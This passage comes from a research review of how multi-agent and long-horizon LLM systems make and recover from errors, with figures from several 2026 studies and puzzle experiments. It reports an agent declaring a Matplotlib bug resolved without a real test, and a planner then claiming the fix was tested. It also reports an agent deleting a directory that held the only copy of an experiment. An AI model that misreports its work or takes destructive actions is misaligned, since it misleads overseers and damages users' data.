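Provider crashes complicate both sets of annotations. In 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which ended the run, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that did not come from any agent. Wang and colleagues confirmed the problem without relying on Claude, by searching the text of the whole Who&When collection. They found the crash in 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs, and the script printed the final answer in 25 of those. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

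Some of these runs might have recovered if they had not crashed, so they are weak evidence that the agents would never have used what they had seen. The search found no such crashes among the CaptainAgent runs, yet 64 percent of the CaptainAgent runs in the sample contained contrary evidence before the failure, so the crashes do not explain the main finding.

### When a near-tie looks like a confident choice

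In another published run, an agent received a caveat but did not act on it. HyperAgent, a system that repairs software, was trying to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where a slider blocked input to other controls. One agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window. Nobody operated the window, so the only output was a message about fonts. The agent reported that the problem "has been resolved", but ended its report with the caveat "The above output is just an example". The planning agent then stated that the solution had been tested and ended the task.

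Often the sender passes on only its final choice, with no caveat for the receiver to overlook. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent choosing among three search queries. The agent gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. The search tool accepts only one query, so the agent sends the first one both times.

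The tool call is identical in the two cases, so no one can tell them apart from the query alone. The call leaves out the probabilities, whose entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The receiver can then rely on a shaky choice more than it should because a well-formed query or a fluent answer looks reliable, which Shi and colleagues call "confidence laundering".

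One of their examples is a question about where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the first agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A second agent that receives only this summary has no reason to look for the ambiguity, which it could discover if it saw the original search results.

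As a remedy, Shi and colleagues favor sending part of the model's hidden state along with each choice. They think a confidence score or a written explanation leaves out too much, including which part of the decision was doubtful. Their three-query example doesn't establish this, since a list of the queries and their probabilities would preserve all the information in the example. The case for hidden states depends on whether they contain useful information that the model doesn't or can't write down, and only experiments can settle that.

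### What the tests of uncertainty signals support

In their first test, Shi and colleagues found that every receiving model they tried was less overconfident when its input included an uncertainty signal. This supports passing on some uncertainty signal, but not specifically a hidden state. Reducing overconfidence can also make agents too cautious, as when warning labels on stored memories led them to escalate requests needlessly.

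The second test compared four kinds of handoff. Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered each HotpotQA question 20 times using a web search. The researchers grouped the 20 answers by meaning and labelled a question as uncertain if its answers were widely spread across groups. A classifier then tried to predict this label from what the model passed on. The first column of results shows how well the classifier ranked uncertain questions above certain ones (0.5 is chance).

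| What the model passed on | Ranking score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a confidence-like score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The hidden state did best on both measures. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because about 79 percent of the questions counted as uncertain under the study's strict definition. If the classifier's test questions had the same mix, always guessing "uncertain" would have beaten the classifier's accuracy at the first two handoffs and matched it at the third.

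The score's poor result also depends on which score the researchers used. They calculated the label from the spread of the 20 answers, so a number expressing that spread would have predicted the label almost perfectly. Producing 20 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, and a hidden state may provide similar information with less. But the test does not show that a single number cannot convey this kind of uncertainty.

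The test also doesn't show whether the signal identifies wrong answers. Mehta and Datta's agent gave the same wrong answer to some questions across runs, and this method would label such questions as certain. The receiver only had to predict the label, so the result provides little evidence about whether an agent would make better decisions with the signal.

In November, *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the receiver's answers improve. One copy of a model reads some private evidence and passes the receiver a set of candidate answers, with a probability and hidden-state numbers for each. A small trained network then revises the probabilities as further evidence arrives. For example, the first copy might read the opening third of a passage, and the receiver then gets the other two thirds one at a time without seeing the first.

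On yes-or-no questions of this kind, the method was right 83.1 percent of the time with Qwen3-8B, compared with 78.7 percent for the best rival. It scored highest on all four benchmarks with both models tested, though with Qwen3-8B it led in mathematics by only one question out of 314. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because its network had trained on 4,096 similar yes-or-no questions, while three of the four rivals only estimate risk and got one extra chance to revise their answers.

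A fairer comparison used Qwen3-8B throughout and changed only what it passed on. Passing on hidden states led to more correct final answers on all four benchmarks than passing on probabilities alone or a 128-token text summary. It also corrected more answers that had started out wrong. This supports using hidden states, at least for small models and summaries that short.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method has practical limits. It needs access to a model's internals, which many commercial models don't provide, and the trained network works only with the model it was fitted to. The method can choose only among candidates that the first copy proposed. People reviewing a handoff also can't read a list of hidden-state numbers.

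In practice, then, most agents must still choose between kinds of text and numbers. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review, stresses that a signal should keep its intended scope when it passes from one model to another. If an agent attaches "0.6" to a search summary, the receiver needs to know whether the doubt concerns the query, the sources or the answer, so it can decide whether to search again, check a page or ask the user. In the soundtrack example, a number would help less than a note that the film had a second composer.

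## 2,518 agent runs labelled step by step

The study of 95 multi-agent failures left out successful runs, so it couldn't show how often agents recover from a mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs, both solved and failed. In 1,851 runs an agent worked in a Linux terminal, which the study calls computer use, and in 565 it tried to fix reported problems in real software. These agents used five models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. In the other 102 runs, eight Claude, Gemini and GPT models analyzed biological data. Runs averaged about 30 steps in the first two groups and 10 in the biology group, and the longest had 200.

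### What counts as a mistake

A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it leads the task away from a solution. Opening the wrong file doesn't count by itself, because it changes nothing.

Under this definition, an agent that is 70 percent confident that the cache is the cause and tries a fix has not made a mistake, even if it is wrong about the cache. It makes a mistake if it keeps rewriting the cache after reading a log that rules it out. The labels therefore miss false conclusions that were reasonable at the time, even though later steps may have depended on them.

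Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. Both values are good for judgments of this kind.

Hindsight may still have influenced the labels. Many of the runs and their original step labels come from *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators worked backwards from the failing test and could see the correct solution. Rahman's team checked these labels against its own definition, but it is hard to judge what an agent should have known at step 12 after seeing how the run ended.

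The condition that a mistake must lead the task away from a solution also lowers the measured recovery rate, because annotators who ignore small slips record fewer of the mistakes that agents easily undo.

### How often agents recover

Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it contains a mistake but still solves the task. Their totals divide the runs as follows:

| | First mistake identified | No mistake identified |
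|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 808 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 |

Agents recovered in 30.5 percent of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake. In 38.5 percent, the agent wrote nothing afterwards that acknowledged the error. In 72.6 percent, the agent either kept acting without correcting the error or declared the task done.

The study's "failure signature" is the combination of no recovery, no detection and continued action, but all three occurred together in only 13.7 percent of these runs. If they were independent, they would coincide in about 19 percent. The actual rate is lower at least partly because the software agents recovered from most of their mistakes, even though they did not detect most of them.

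The 588 failures without an identified mistake make up 43 percent of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe them as building up gradually. They resemble the preface paradox, since every step looked acceptable but the whole was wrong. Some may have come from reasonable conclusions that turned out to be false, and others from tasks that were too hard, but the labels don't separate these cases.

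An agent can also do serious damage while solving a task. In one run that counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across the runs, and 54 percent of those actions had been labelled correct.

### Why noticing a mistake doesn't help much

The overall recovery rate combines two domains with very different rates. Software agents solved the task in 72 percent of runs with a mistake, and computer-use agents in 19 percent. Computer use supplied 829 of the 1,122 runs, so the average is closer to its rate. If each domain had supplied the same number of runs, the average would have been about 45 percent.

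Software agents often recovered even though their reasoning missed the mistake 76 percent of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the environment. If an agent edits the wrong function and the test still fails, it can try another function. A passing test will then confirm the repair, even if the agent never recognizes that its first edit was a mistake.

Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but their environment gave them less help in finding and confirming a fix. In the few science runs, agents mostly missed their mistakes and didn't recover. When agents noticed a mistake, an error message had usually pointed to it. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

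Within each domain, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered 76 percent of the time whether or not they noticed. Computer-use agents recovered 18 percent of the time when they noticed and 16 percent when they didn't. The rates in this comparison differ slightly from the overall recovery rates.

Pooling the domains would be misleading. Suppose there are 100 software runs, in which agents notice 24 mistakes, and 300 computer-use runs, in which they notice 225. With the recovery rates above, agents would recover from 24 percent of the mistakes they noticed and 46 percent of those they missed. Noticing a mistake would seem to make recovery less likely, but only because most of the noticed mistakes came from computer use, where recovery is rare.

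The feedback explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by withholding test results from software agents or giving computer-use agents better checks. The tasks also differ in difficulty and in how many actions an agent can undo. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between domains "directional" because the samples are smaller.

Giving agents more rounds doesn't seem to help much either. When Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38.0 percent of tasks within 40 rounds and 41.7 percent within 100, with no improvement after that. GPT-5 stopped improving at 40. Li and colleagues suggest that agents spend the extra rounds on trial and error instead of correcting an early wrong hypothesis. The same plateau would appear if the remaining tasks were too hard for the models.

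Li and colleagues also conclude that agents gather useful evidence but fail to act on it, as the agents in the multi-agent study often did. Their figures support this less clearly. Ineffective steps rose from 22 percent of all steps in solved runs to 40 percent in failed ones, while correct changes fell from 30 to 21 percent. The remaining steps were useful exploration, so that share also fell by nine points, from 48 to 39 percent. Failed runs seem to have had fewer correct actions and also less evidence to act on.

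### Why wrong steps come in bursts

Rahman and colleagues measured how errors cluster by comparing steps that follow a correct step with steps that follow a wrong one.

| | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 |

These ratios don't measure how much one mistake causes the next. As on ALFWorld, mistakes cluster partly because some tasks are harder than others. The labels also count the consequences of a mistake as further mistakes. The experiments on self-conditioning avoided both problems, though on a much simpler task.

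The percentages also show that most bursts of wrong steps are short. If whether a step is wrong depended only on the previous step, a burst would last 1.7 steps on average in software and 2.4 in computer use. An agent can therefore return to steps that look correct without repairing the original damage.

This helps explain why about 84 percent of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step labelled correct, which Rahman and colleagues call silent failures. Most runs would end that way in any case, because 96 percent of all software steps and 89 percent of computer-use steps had that label. A failed run with no identified mistake is also silent by definition. Still, the 84 percent figure shows that an agent's last step is a poor guide to whether the task succeeded.

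### How many mistakes are unverified assumptions?

Rahman and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the 6,967 wrong steps in the software and computer-use runs by type of mistake. The model used 78 of the 88 categories they had defined in advance, which were grouped into ten families. It also labelled each mistake as a root fault (a new error) or a cascade (a consequence of an earlier error). For example, if an agent wrongly assumes that a computer has the latest version of a program, and the older version rejects three of its commands, the assumption is a root fault and the three rejected commands are cascades.

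Gemini 3.5 Flash repeated the classification as a check. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.66 on the family and 0.64 on root or cascade, but only 0.30 on the exact category. Both models come from Google and may make similar errors, so even the higher figures are limited evidence that the labels are right.

The last column of the table is calculated from the family totals and root shares:

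| Family | Mistakes | Share that are root faults | Approximate root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 3,144 | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | 1,674 | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | 749 | 69% | 517 |
| Tools and environment | 479 | 75% | 359 |
| Memory | 86 | 74% | 64 |
| Five other families | 835 | 42% | 350 |

Action mistakes, such as rejected commands and repeated actions, were the most common, but about two-thirds of them were consequences of something earlier. They made up 45 percent of all mistakes and 24 percent of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning mistakes together made up 35 percent of all mistakes and 46 percent of first mistakes. Action mistakes still accounted for more root faults than any other category, so agents also make many new errors when carrying out their plans.

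Root faults fell from 58 percent of all faults in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last third. Part of this decline is automatic, because a run's first fault cannot result from an earlier one.

Several categories describe an agent relying on something it hasn't checked. The reasoning family includes assuming an untrue fact and jumping to a conclusion without gathering the necessary evidence. The tools and environment family includes assuming that a program is installed and assuming the state of the system without looking. The memory family includes building on a flawed earlier result as if it were correct, which is very close to what happened in the cache example. Syntax errors and wrong command options, by contrast, are plain execution errors.

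The two models agreed too little on exact categories for the count in each category to mean much, but the family totals give a rough ceiling on the number of unverified assumptions. The reasoning, tools and memory families contain 1,314 mistakes (19 percent of the total) and about 940 root faults (30 percent of all root faults). The number of unverified assumptions in these families must be lower, because they also cover errors such as misusing a tool.

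However, other families may contain hidden assumptions. The most common single category was a strategy that could not achieve the goal, and an agent might choose such a strategy because of an unchecked belief. The judge never used the categories for overconfidence or for guessing when an instruction was ambiguous, probably because each mistake got only one category and an overconfident guess also fits "false assumption".

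More than half of all mistakes were consequences of earlier ones, but the labels don't separate errors that spread through the agent's beliefs from those that spread through broken files. If an incomplete edit breaks a program, later commands will fail whatever the agent believes about the edit.

The data are therefore good evidence that early errors of judgment lead to many later ones, but much weaker evidence for the more specific claim that agents turn probable conclusions into unquestioned premises. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) supports that claim more directly for agents that search and write reports. It finds that their errors often arise when they repeatedly use weakly supported claims as evidence.

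### Can another model find the first mistake?

A second model could help an agent recover if it could find where the run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six large models on TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 of their labelled runs. Each model read a whole run and either named the first wrong step or said there was none. The table shows the best result in each domain. The last two rows use F1, which here is lowered by false alarms and missed failures.

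| | Software | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the exact step | 26.8% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Came within three steps | 48.7% | 54.2% | 84.2% |
| F1 for detecting a failed run | 69.9% | 88.2% | 80.0% |
| F1 from flagging every run | 67.5% | 85.7% | 54.3% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. The last row, calculated from the number of failed runs in each domain, weakens this conclusion for software and computer use. The best model there did only slightly better than labelling every run a failure. The models also erred in opposite directions. In software, GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32 percent of failed runs.

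Some of the difficulty may come from asking a model to judge a whole run at once. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, had GPT-5.4 judge each model call and tool call separately on another benchmark. The share of its flagged locations that matched human labels rose from 29 to 82 percent on general-assistant tasks and from 7 to 86 percent on software tasks. This measure ignores errors the judge misses and doesn't require it to find the first one. The team works for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools.

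Organizing the record of a run also helps in finding errors. Li and colleagues arranged each run as a tree that separates steps that change something from steps that only gather information. With this tree and other tools, GPT-5's F1 for finding the wrong steps rose from 19 to 48 percent. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* reports that checking each claim against the evidence in the run worked better than asking a model for the errors directly, though finding the first error remained difficult.

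### A small verifier that chooses among runs

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step of a run as correct or wrong, using 1,904 labelled software and computer-use runs. Scout first learned to imitate explanations by Gemini 3 Flash that matched the human labels. It then wrote its own analyses, and reinforcement learning rewarded those whose labels matched the human ones.

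The reward had to stop Scout from calling every step correct, which would usually be right because most steps are. For a failed run, the main part of the reward was

share of correct steps labelled correct × share of wrong steps labelled wrong.

Suppose a run has 90 correct steps and 10 wrong ones. Calling every step correct clears all 90 but catches none of the 10, which gives 1 × 0 = 0. Averaging the two shares would give 0.5. Clearing 81 of the correct steps and catching 6 of the wrong ones gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A smaller part of the reward depended on judging the whole run correctly.

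Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models it was compared with. It could also locate mistakes in science runs, which it had never seen in training. This suggests that locating mistakes depends heavily on the right training examples.

The more practical test used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes why agents need such help. In one large study, more attempts did not reliably improve results, because agents couldn't tell which attempt had succeeded.

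| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro picks | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash picks | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Scout picks | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout leads the next best verifier by about five of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by three of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On science tasks, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1 to 53.2 percent. The gains seem real but modest outside the terminal tasks, which supplied most of Scout's training runs.

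Scout ranked the attempts by its estimate of how likely each whole run was to be correct, so this test doesn't show that finding the first mistake helps an agent repair a run. Choosing among attempts also works only if at least one succeeded, so it can't help when every attempt depends on the same false assumption.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing repair. They gave agents a diagnosis of a failed run and had them try again with the same budget, and success rates rose for every model. Some failed runs would succeed on any second attempt, so the diagnosis may not account for the whole gain.

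### Do different failures appear on longer tasks?

Rahman and colleagues recorded where in a run each mistake occurred. Tool and environment faults fell from 14 percent of mistakes in the first third to about 3 percent in the last. Faults in ending the task or checking the work appeared mostly near the end, while memory faults were rare throughout. Position within a run is different from task length, which the HORIZON study varied directly.

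For HORIZON, described in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks that agents could already do, either by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. Of their 3,132 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, 1,995 failed.

Success rates often collapsed when tasks got slightly longer. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 percent on the shortest tasks to 41, 26 and then 7 percent as length increased. If the longer tasks were just independent copies of the shortest one, it would take about 34 copies to bring success down to 7 percent. The extra difficulty probably came from coordinating the parts. The model also had to write its whole plan in advance, so it couldn't notice a problem and recover.

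A language model then assigned the failures to seven categories. Planning errors were the most common, at 65 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's. Memory limits accounted for 18 percent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2 percent of Claude's.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But their published breakdowns are by domain and model, so they don't show how the mix of failures changes with task length. The summary figures are also inconsistent. The overall share of failures from memory, forgetting and false assumptions is listed as 27.5 percent, but the breakdown by model lists 20.8 percent for GPT-5-mini and 6.6 percent for Claude, and no average of those two can reach 27.5.

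The study's category most relevant to this report is "history error accumulation", in which an early mistake persists and later steps treat it as correct. For example, if a database table wrongly includes deleted records, every later analysis that uses it is wrong. This category accounted for only 0.1 percent of failures on operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. False assumptions were also uncommon, at 7.5 percent of GPT-5-mini's database failures and between 1 and 5 percent of the two models' web failures.

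These figures count against the idea that agents often fail by building on unchecked conclusions, but they may undercount such failures. The shares add up to roughly 100 percent, so each failed run seems to have received a single label, even though Wang and colleagues say that the categories can overlap. A judge that must name one cause for the database failure can reasonably choose the bad query that created the table, and the label then leaves out everything that was built on it. People also checked the labels on only 40 runs, a sample that would probably contain no cases of a category this rare. In that check, kappa was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the model and one annotator.

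## Puzzles of thousands of moves: voting, lookahead and checking

An agent can safely build on earlier steps without rechecking them if each one is almost certain to be right. Puzzles are useful for testing ways to reach that reliability because researchers know the correct move at every point.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Leading reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution rarely got past five or six disks.

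The MAKER system makes separate model calls for every move. Each prompt contains the previous move, the current position and a strategy that always determines the next move. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. Prompts omit the rest of the run, so the model has no old mistakes in its context to imitate.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one leads every other by *k* votes. It then accepts that answer and never returns to it.

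### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers are identical. This is the worst case, because wrong answers that differ from one another split their votes. Now take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If it contains *j* wrong votes, it contains *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the second, whatever *j* is. Every winning sequence has such a counterpart, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins:

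P(one step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If the steps are independent, the chance that all *s* of them are right is this probability multiplied by itself *s* times:

P(all steps are right) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

The table applies the formula to a million steps with *p* at 0.95.

| Lead required | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that all million steps are right | Average votes per step |
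|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 20 | almost 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 130,000 | 0.0005 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.67 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 1 in 47 million | 0.98 | 6.7 |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong step about 19 times rarer, because 0.95/0.05 is 19. A task 19 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger. Under the constant-error model, a longer task instead requires the language model itself to have a proportionally lower error rate.

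Voting works best on single moves. If each answer contained 100 moves, and each move had a probability *p* = 0.95 of being right, only 0.6 percent of answers would be entirely right, and MAKER would need far more samples before enough of them matched.

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that votes on the same step are independent, but only the second assumption matters much. With a lead of six, the error probabilities of the million steps add up to 0.021, so the chance that all are right is at least 0.979 even if errors at different steps are related. The right answer must also be more likely than any other answer at every step. If a model gives the right answer to one step 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a lead of three selects the right answer only 23 percent of the time, and raising the lead to six lowers that to 8 percent.

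### What happened in the full run

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, because it was the cheapest of the commercial models for the reliability they wanted. Its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 moves. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 35 percent chance of a perfect run with a lead of two votes and 99.9 percent with a lead of three. They required a lead of three, and MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

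The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, often because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it helped by making errors less correlated. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Without the rule, both were wrong much more often.

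One move, number 10,241, still needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some answers the model read a list from the wrong end. It took disk 14 to be on top of a peg whose top disk was disk 2, and illegally moved disk 13 onto that peg. The wrong answers recorded the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes, and the right answer won.

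A pilot test could easily have missed this move. Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 random moves twice and found none that it got wrong both times. That is good evidence that hard moves are rare, but a sample of that size has only about a 1 percent chance of including any particular move.

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the prompt supplies the strategy, the task divides naturally into single moves, and the current position and previous move are enough to determine the next move. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how an agent should find such a division on its own. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, agents voted on how to split each problem as well as on the answers. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

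### When the most common answer is wrong

Checkers Jumping is a much shorter puzzle, but voting fails on it. It starts with *n* red pieces on the left of a row, *n* blue pieces on the right and one empty square between them. The player must swap the two colors by sliding pieces forward or jumping them over one piece of the other color, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time.

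On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini never exceeded 8 percent on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero for most moves but above 50 percent for a few once there were 12 pieces on each side. On these hard steps, the model usually chose the right move and then miscopied the board, for example by leaving one red piece out of a long unbroken row. It made the same mistake so consistently that taking more votes only confirmed it, much as Mehta and Datta's agent reached the same wrong answer in run after run.

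In LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, the model starts each step by making several separate predictions of the next move and the resulting board. If they all agree, the software accepts the prediction. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. The software rejects any of these rollouts that contradicts a move it has already accepted. It counts each remaining rollout's prediction for the current step as a vote, until one prediction leads by three.

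The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The column for voting also uses a lead of three.

| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
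| | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Length alone can't explain the failures of voting. GPT-5.2 with voting solved 96 percent of the puzzles with 16 pieces per side but none with 15, although the smaller puzzle takes 33 fewer moves. Voting fails when a puzzle contains a step that the model usually gets wrong. LEAD got all three models past sizes where voting failed completely, though Qwen did worse with LEAD than with voting at 14 pieces.

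### How a rollout gets past a hard step

Pushkin and Abbé suggest that looking ahead lets a model notice when a wrong move leads to a contradiction later. Their results support another explanation at least as strongly: a hard step becomes easier when the model reaches it from an earlier position.

GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 pieces per side was step 63. Rollouts that began at step 63 got it right only half the time, but those that began two steps earlier always did. Of the rollouts that began at step 62, 74 percent got step 62 right and 74 percent got step 63 right, presumably the same ones. Once the software has accepted the correct step 62, it rejects the 26 percent that got that step wrong, and nearly all the remaining rollouts from step 62 are right about step 63. Each round of voting on step 63 adds one of these reliable votes and one that is right half the time, so the wrong answer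 can hardly ever take the lead.

Pushkin and Abbé also tested LEAD with parts removed. When they cut the rollouts off at the current step, so that the model no longer looked ahead, o4-mini's success rate at 13 pieces fell from 76 to 28 percent. When they kept the lookahead but used only rollouts from the current position, the success rate fell to zero. Both parts help, but combining predictions from different starting points matters more.

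LEAD's first stage calls for rollouts only when the predictions disagree, so the software accepts a wrong answer at once when they all agree on it. If the right answer turns up 5 percent of the time, 17 predictions will all miss it 42 percent of the time, and 70 will all miss it only 3 percent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of predictions to 70 for the largest puzzles with GPT-5.2 and Qwen. With 17 pieces per side, GPT-5.2 used about 44 million tokens per puzzle, roughly 21 times as many as voting did.

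Asking a different model might be a cheaper remedy, because the models Pushkin and Abbé compared had largely different hard steps. They also suggest, but haven't tested, numbering the pieces like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical symbols.

### Choosing the step that looks best

In both puzzles the model knew the strategy and only had to carry it out. An agent that must choose its own route can also go wrong by taking whichever step looks best at the moment. Wang, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), using questions that an agent answers by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the agent follows one link from the film to the director and another to the birthplace. Every graph contained a correct path, so a failure had to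 come from the agent's choices.

They compared four ways of choosing a link. The single-step agent takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps several partial paths open but still ranks them by the scores of their steps. The lookahead agent simulates where each link leads before choosing. Their own method, FLARE, simulates many paths, usually three steps deep. A model compares the outcomes, and FLARE uses the results to revise its estimate of each first step. It then takes one step and plans again from the new position.

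Wang and colleagues also identified traps, which are links that score well immediately but lead to a poor part of the graph.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell into a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average position of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

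The single-step agent typically made its first error within two steps and recovered from it about 5 percent of the time. Keeping more paths open didn't protect the agent from traps, because the traps still scored best. Even with FLARE's lookahead, about 70 percent of first errors went unrepaired, so lookahead helps more by preventing errors than by undoing them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first choice was responsible by fixing it for every method. The methods performed equally well when they had to begin with a correct link, and all of them failed when they had to begin with a trap. The first result is more informative, since the researchers had selected the traps for leading to bad outcomes.

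They also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. If an agent scores option A above option B, one can design a task in which A leads to no reward and B leads to a reward of any size. This is a worst-case result, and the same construction works against limited lookahead if the reward lies beyond the lookahead depth.

On the hardest set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8 to 71.8 percent across eight combinations of model and agent software. On ALFWorld, it completed 77.8 percent of the household tasks, compared with 61.3 percent for an ordinary agent and 77.4 percent for one trained by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues argue that completing long tasks reliably requires explicit planning during the run, but the near-tie suggests that training can provide much of the same benefit.

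Simulation also requires a way to predict what an action will do, which a knowledge graph makes easy. The agent investigating out-of-date prices can't simulate what the database log will show before reading it, but it can try a repair on a copy of the application before changing the real one. It can also commit to one action at a time and leave the rest of the plan open, as FLARE does.

### Checking an answer without voting on it

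A simple length check could have caught the main error in Checkers Jumping, where the model drops a red piece and returns a board that is one square too short. If the software discarded every board of the wrong length, most of the wrong votes would disappear, and the right answer could win even at a step where the model usually fails. MAKER already runs a similar check, discarding any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

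Such a check rules out only one kind of mistake. Trained verifiers cover more kinds but also make errors, so some risk still accumulates as the number of steps grows. Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of its steps wrong, and a verifier catches 90 percent of these and never rejects a correct step. Even if the agent redoes each rejected step until the verifier accepts it, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is only about 59 percent.

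Formal proof avoids this. In September 2026, OpenAI settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems by proving that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a group of 10,000 agents found the proof. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that finding the proof took about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write a version in the programming language Lean and verify it.

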